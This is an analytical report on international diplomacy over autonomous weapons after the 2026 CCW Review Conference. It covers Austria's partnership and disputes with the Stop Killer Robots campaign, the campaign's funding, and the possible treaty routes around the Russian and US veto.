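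The pro-treaty majority made most of the overnight concessions to bring Russia and the United States on board. In the hallways, delegates said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Russia reportedly rejected the 2:00 text because it included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the draft an hour and a half later.

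The evidence about the United States is less specific. Løvold says the United States and Russia both weakened the text, but he attributes the last objections to Russia alone. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP only that "some countries" had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

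AP attributed the resistance to both powers' wish for more freedom to develop such weapons. The United States has also argued on principle, maintaining in its 2023 declaration that autonomous weapons have legitimate uses in battle if armies use them lawfully and within a responsible human chain of command. On that view, voluntary standards are enough. A treaty supporter would answer that voluntary standards let each government judge for itself whether its chain of command is responsible.

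Thöni described the result as the start of two years of work on an international instrument, which should determine which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate. Løvold saw an instrument without clear content or legal status. Both descriptions fit the mandate, because it allows but does not require a protocol.

The word "elaborate" in the Geneva mandate is less of an obstacle to a treaty than the rest of the sentence. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished convention five years later. But that committee was explicitly set up to produce a convention and could settle disputes by a vote. The Geneva mandate specifies only "an instrument" and requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can block any draft that contains binding rules.

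## How do Austria and Stop Killer Robots work together, and where do they disagree?

Stop Killer Robots lobbies governments to vote for Austria's General Assembly resolutions, but has complained publicly that Austria asks for too little in them. Austria and the campaign both want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the campaign would ban more weapons and is more willing to negotiate without the states that object.

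### What the campaign wants

Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, according to its *Annual Report 2020* (2022). Its *Annual Report 2025* puts its membership at 301 organisations in 76 countries. The nine-member steering committee includes Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Article 36. Automated Decision Research, which counts the states that support a treaty, is the campaign's own research team, so much of the published evidence on governments' positions comes from people campaigning for a treaty.

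The campaign's Austrian branch tries to influence politicians and the public in Austria. By March 2025 Faika El-Nagashi, a member of the Austrian parliament, had signed the campaign's pledge to urge her government to negotiate new law, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Later that year Austrian campaigners held an event in Vienna at which colleagues from Sri Lanka, Canada, the Gambia and Hungary appeared as holograms.

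At first the campaign concentrated on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. By February 2023 it was also calling for a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, as Jacqulyn Kantack, a Harvard law student who had worked for Human Rights Watch, wrote that year. It wants rules that keep the remaining autonomous weapons under human control. The campaign argues that a weapon that uses sensors to pick out people treats them as data points, and that biased software may misjudge some groups more often than others.

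Suppose a government installs a gun at its border that fires at anyone who enters a closed strip of land. The campaign would ban the gun because it targets people. Under Austria's narrower wording, which bans attacks on people "in a manner" that violates their dignity, the government could argue that fences and warning signs make the gun acceptable. The ICRC, another of Austria's main partners, also wants the full ban.

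In 2025 the campaign also extended its work to software that suggests targets for a person to approve. It had been alarmed by reports that Israeli forces in Gaza approved such suggestions with minimal checking. These systems fall outside Austria's definition of an autonomous weapon because a human still, at least formally, makes the final selection.

### Who does what

Austria can submit a resolution, vote on it and invite other governments to Vienna, while Stop Killer Robots works to persuade governments and attract attention. Before the 2023 vote on Austria's first resolution, the campaign contacted diplomats and officials from 171 states and worked closely with the co-sponsors to secure votes, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024). Supporters staged public actions in cities including Johannesburg and Oslo, and campaigners projected their message onto buildings in Manhattan. That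 year the campaign's staff and researchers gave interviews to the *New York Times*, *Le Monde* and the BBC.

The campaign credits this work for the 164 votes in favour. The work may have won some of them, but many governments would probably have voted yes anyway, because the resolution only requested a report. The campaign's later lobbying may have mattered more. It urged governments to send the Secretary-General their views for the report, and 58 states did. Writing a submission takes a ministry more effort than voting yes, so a reminder is more likely to make a difference.

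Automated Decision Research also keeps a public record of every UN member's position on a treaty, so Austria and the campaign can see which governments they still have to persuade. The number of states in favour rose from 86 in February 2023 to 117 in March 2024 and 130 in August 2026. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, the campaign's executive director, put the number of opponents at about a dozen. That leaves roughly fifty states in neither group.

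The two also brief diplomats together. In October 2023 Austria hosted a panel about human control during the General Assembly, and a campaign researcher spoke on it. Two years later Austria and the campaign jointly hosted an event during the First Committee's session, where the Austrian ministry's disarmament director joined speakers from the campaign and the ICRC.

The campaign works with other governments in a similar way. It held its own global meeting in San José from 20 to 22 February 2023, just before Costa Rica's regional conference opened there. According to Kantack, the campaign invited Costa Rica's vice-minister for multilateral affairs to its closing session, and Costa Rica let non-governmental organisations speak at the government conference and sit on its panels. The campaign also says it supported the Caribbean and West African conferences, but doesn't say how.

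Before Austria's conference in April 2024, the campaign worked "in partnership with Austria" to get many states to attend. On 28 April, the day before the conference opened, it held a civil society forum at Palais Wertheim in Vienna. The forum had 180 registered participants and 38 speakers, including Kmentt and Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. The Austrian Foreign Ministry advertised the forum in its conference notice but described it as independent. About 60 campaigners then attended the conference. By mid-2025, 40 states had endorsed the conference chair's summary, according to the campaign, far fewer than had attended.

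### Does Austria fund the campaign?

The campaign's accounts don't show whether the Austrian Foreign Ministry has funded it. The 2025 accounts start in August, when the campaign began to operate as an independent Swiss association, and list 720,939 Swiss francs in donations and 477,813 in grants. The campaign says that most of its funding that year came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva. It names no government as a donor, but it doesn't say where the foundation's money came from.

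Before August 2025, Mines Action Canada, a member organisation, managed the campaign's money, so a grant from the ministry in those years would not appear in the 2025 accounts. The campaign gave money to members for work in Austria in 2024–25 through a small grants programme that paid out 232,280 US dollars worldwide.

### The dispute over the 2025 resolution

In an August 2024 statement to the CCW's expert group in Geneva, Stop Killer Robots (2024) urged states to adopt a General Assembly resolution that autumn "mandating negotiations" on a treaty. It argued that a small minority could not block progress in the Assembly, and that negotiators there could address human rights and the targeting of people, both missing from the expert group's rolling text.

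The campaign also had reason to worry about its own access to the talks, because Russia argued at the same session that observers such as non-governmental organisations must not speak in official plenary meetings (Stop Killer Robots, 2024).

Austria's 2024 resolution provided for two days of consultations instead. There, on 12 May 2025, Marit Seyer of the campaign's Austrian branch praised Austria's Vienna conference as "a major moment". She asked states to meet again under the Assembly and to adopt a "more ambitious" resolution that set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

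The resolution that Austria and its partners put forward that autumn left any negotiations to the CCW, dropped the UN consultations and only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges", without saying where or how. Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiations urgently.

Austria does not seem to have explained these choices publicly. It probably made them because the expert group still had a year of work left and 42 states had just backed its text. Another probable reason is that starting separate negotiations in New York would have supported Russia's complaint about the Assembly route and forced a choice on governments that preferred to keep the talks in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots described the text as a "modest approach" meant to support the expert group without prejudging its result.

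The modest text kept its large majority but lost some sponsors. Stop Killer Robots counted 43 co-sponsors alongside Austria in 2023 and 30 in 2025. Some governments may have lost interest because the text asked for little, though they could have had other reasons.

Over 120 states had said publicly that they wanted a treaty, so the campaign could fairly claim a majority for one. But they might not all have voted to open negotiations in the Assembly in 2025, while the CCW was still at work, so Austria's caution about that step seems reasonable. Dropping the consultations is harder to defend, because they gave states outside the CCW the hearing that Kmentt says those states need.

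The two positions moved closer during the following year. Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) that getting a treaty mattered more than where states negotiated it. By August 2026 it was asking the CCW's Review Conference to open negotiations with a one-year limit. In October, Austria and six other states proposed negotiations on a similar timetable.

### Routes around the veto

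The Review Conference in November instead gave the parties two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. According to Løvold, Van Rooijen responded that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, went further in its statement *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), writing, "We must take the issue elsewhere."

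Stop Killer Robots had prepared for this result. Its August briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), recommended a little-known procedure in Article 8 of the CCW. A state or group of states sends the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol, and the Secretary-General asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, currently at least 65 states, a negotiating conference must follow. States outside the CCW may also attend.

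In September, 70 CCW parties supported negotiations based on the rolling text, so the proposal might get enough votes. It would fail if six of them refused and no other party replaced them. Some might well refuse, because they supported negotiations on the understanding that the CCW would decide by consensus. The briefing also doesn't explain how the conference would make decisions. If it required consensus, Russia could attend and block the protocol there.

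The campaign did not insist on Article 8. It wrote that starting mattered more than the exact route or forum, and that states "that still value international law" should go ahead if others refused. That leaves open a mandate from the General Assembly or a separate conference convened by willing states, both of which Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic had recommended to campaigners and governments in San José in 2023.

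| Route | What it takes to start | Who can take part | Earlier treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8 of the CCW | A written proposal and the agreement of at least 65 parties | All states | None of the three bans discussed below |
| General Assembly mandate | A majority vote in the Assembly | All UN members | Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 |
| Conference of willing states | An invitation from one or more governments | States that accept the organisers' terms | Landmine ban, 1997; cluster munitions ban, 2008 |

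The landmine and cluster munition bans both came from disappointment with the CCW. In 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them, so Canada invited willing states to conclude a ban by the end of the following year. Austria wrote the first draft and hosted a meeting in Vienna to discuss it. Ten years later the CCW's parties failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions. Norway then started a separate process in Oslo, which Austria helped steer. Each process produced a treaty in less than a year and a half.

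Austria pursued the nuclear weapons ban through the UN General Assembly. At a conference in Vienna in December 2014, it pledged to work for new law against nuclear weapons and invited other states to join the pledge. Two years later, it was one of the leading sponsors of the resolution that convened the treaty negotiations.

Campaigners were already citing these examples after the CCW's previous Review Conference, in 2021, failed to open negotiations. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International called on committed states to lead "an external process" like those on landmines and cluster munitions, according to Amnesty International UK. But autonomous weapons would be harder to ban, because an inspector can recognise a landmine, whereas an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remote-controlled one and differ only in its software.

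### Would a treaty without the military powers matter?

Critics of all three routes argue that a treaty would not constrain the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons, because those countries would not join. There is good evidence for this, since the United States, Russia and China joined neither the cluster munition ban nor the landmine ban, and in 2023 the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions. A treaty might even put its members at a disadvantage against an enemy that ignored it.

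The campaign replies in its August 2026 briefing that the willing states should make rules anyway, to protect civilians and to keep existing legal principles from eroding. It also hopes that stigmatizing the weapons will affect governments outside the treaty. It has pointed out that the states ready to negotiate include some with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons.

The last point is probably the campaign's best answer. France, Germany and Italy have large arms industries and joined the 2025 statement in favour of negotiations. If they accepted a treaty, it would bind major manufacturers even if the United States and Russia stayed out. They joined the landmine and cluster munition bans but not the nuclear ban, so their support for a treaty made outside the CCW is possible but far from certain. They might also be less willing to join if the treaty banned every autonomous weapon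 that targets people, as the campaign wants.

The new two-year mandate gives such governments a reason to wait. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that committed states were increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it remained blocked. He thinks their decision to start something like the Oslo process depends on their political will and on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028.

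### What Austria has said since November 2026

Austria has criticised the Geneva result but has not endorsed any alternative to it. Beate Meinl-Reisinger, the foreign minister, called it "disappointing" and said Austria had fought for a stronger negotiating position, according to Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة* (2026). She promised to keep working for rules but did not say in which forum.

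On 30 November the Austrian parliament's foreign affairs committee unanimously adopted a motion from the three governing parties. The committee asked Meinl-Reisinger to keep working for a binding ban on autonomous weapons without human control over critical functions, and for a legal framework for other autonomous weapons. APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026) reports that she should do this "particularly" within the UN and also seek a common EU position. The wording would allow her to return to the CCW or the General Assembly, and does not rule out a separate conference.

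The Greens wanted Austria to start with a national law against fully autonomous weapons that operate unpredictably and attack people. Gudrun Kugler of the governing People's Party said the two sides agreed on practically all the core demands, but there were concerns about Austria acting alone. David Stögmüller of the Greens answered that a national ban would make Austria's position abroad more credible. He said the resistance came, as far as he could tell, from a single department in the Defence Ministry. Austria has acted alone before, banning landmines and cluster munitions under its own law before the international treaties on them existed.
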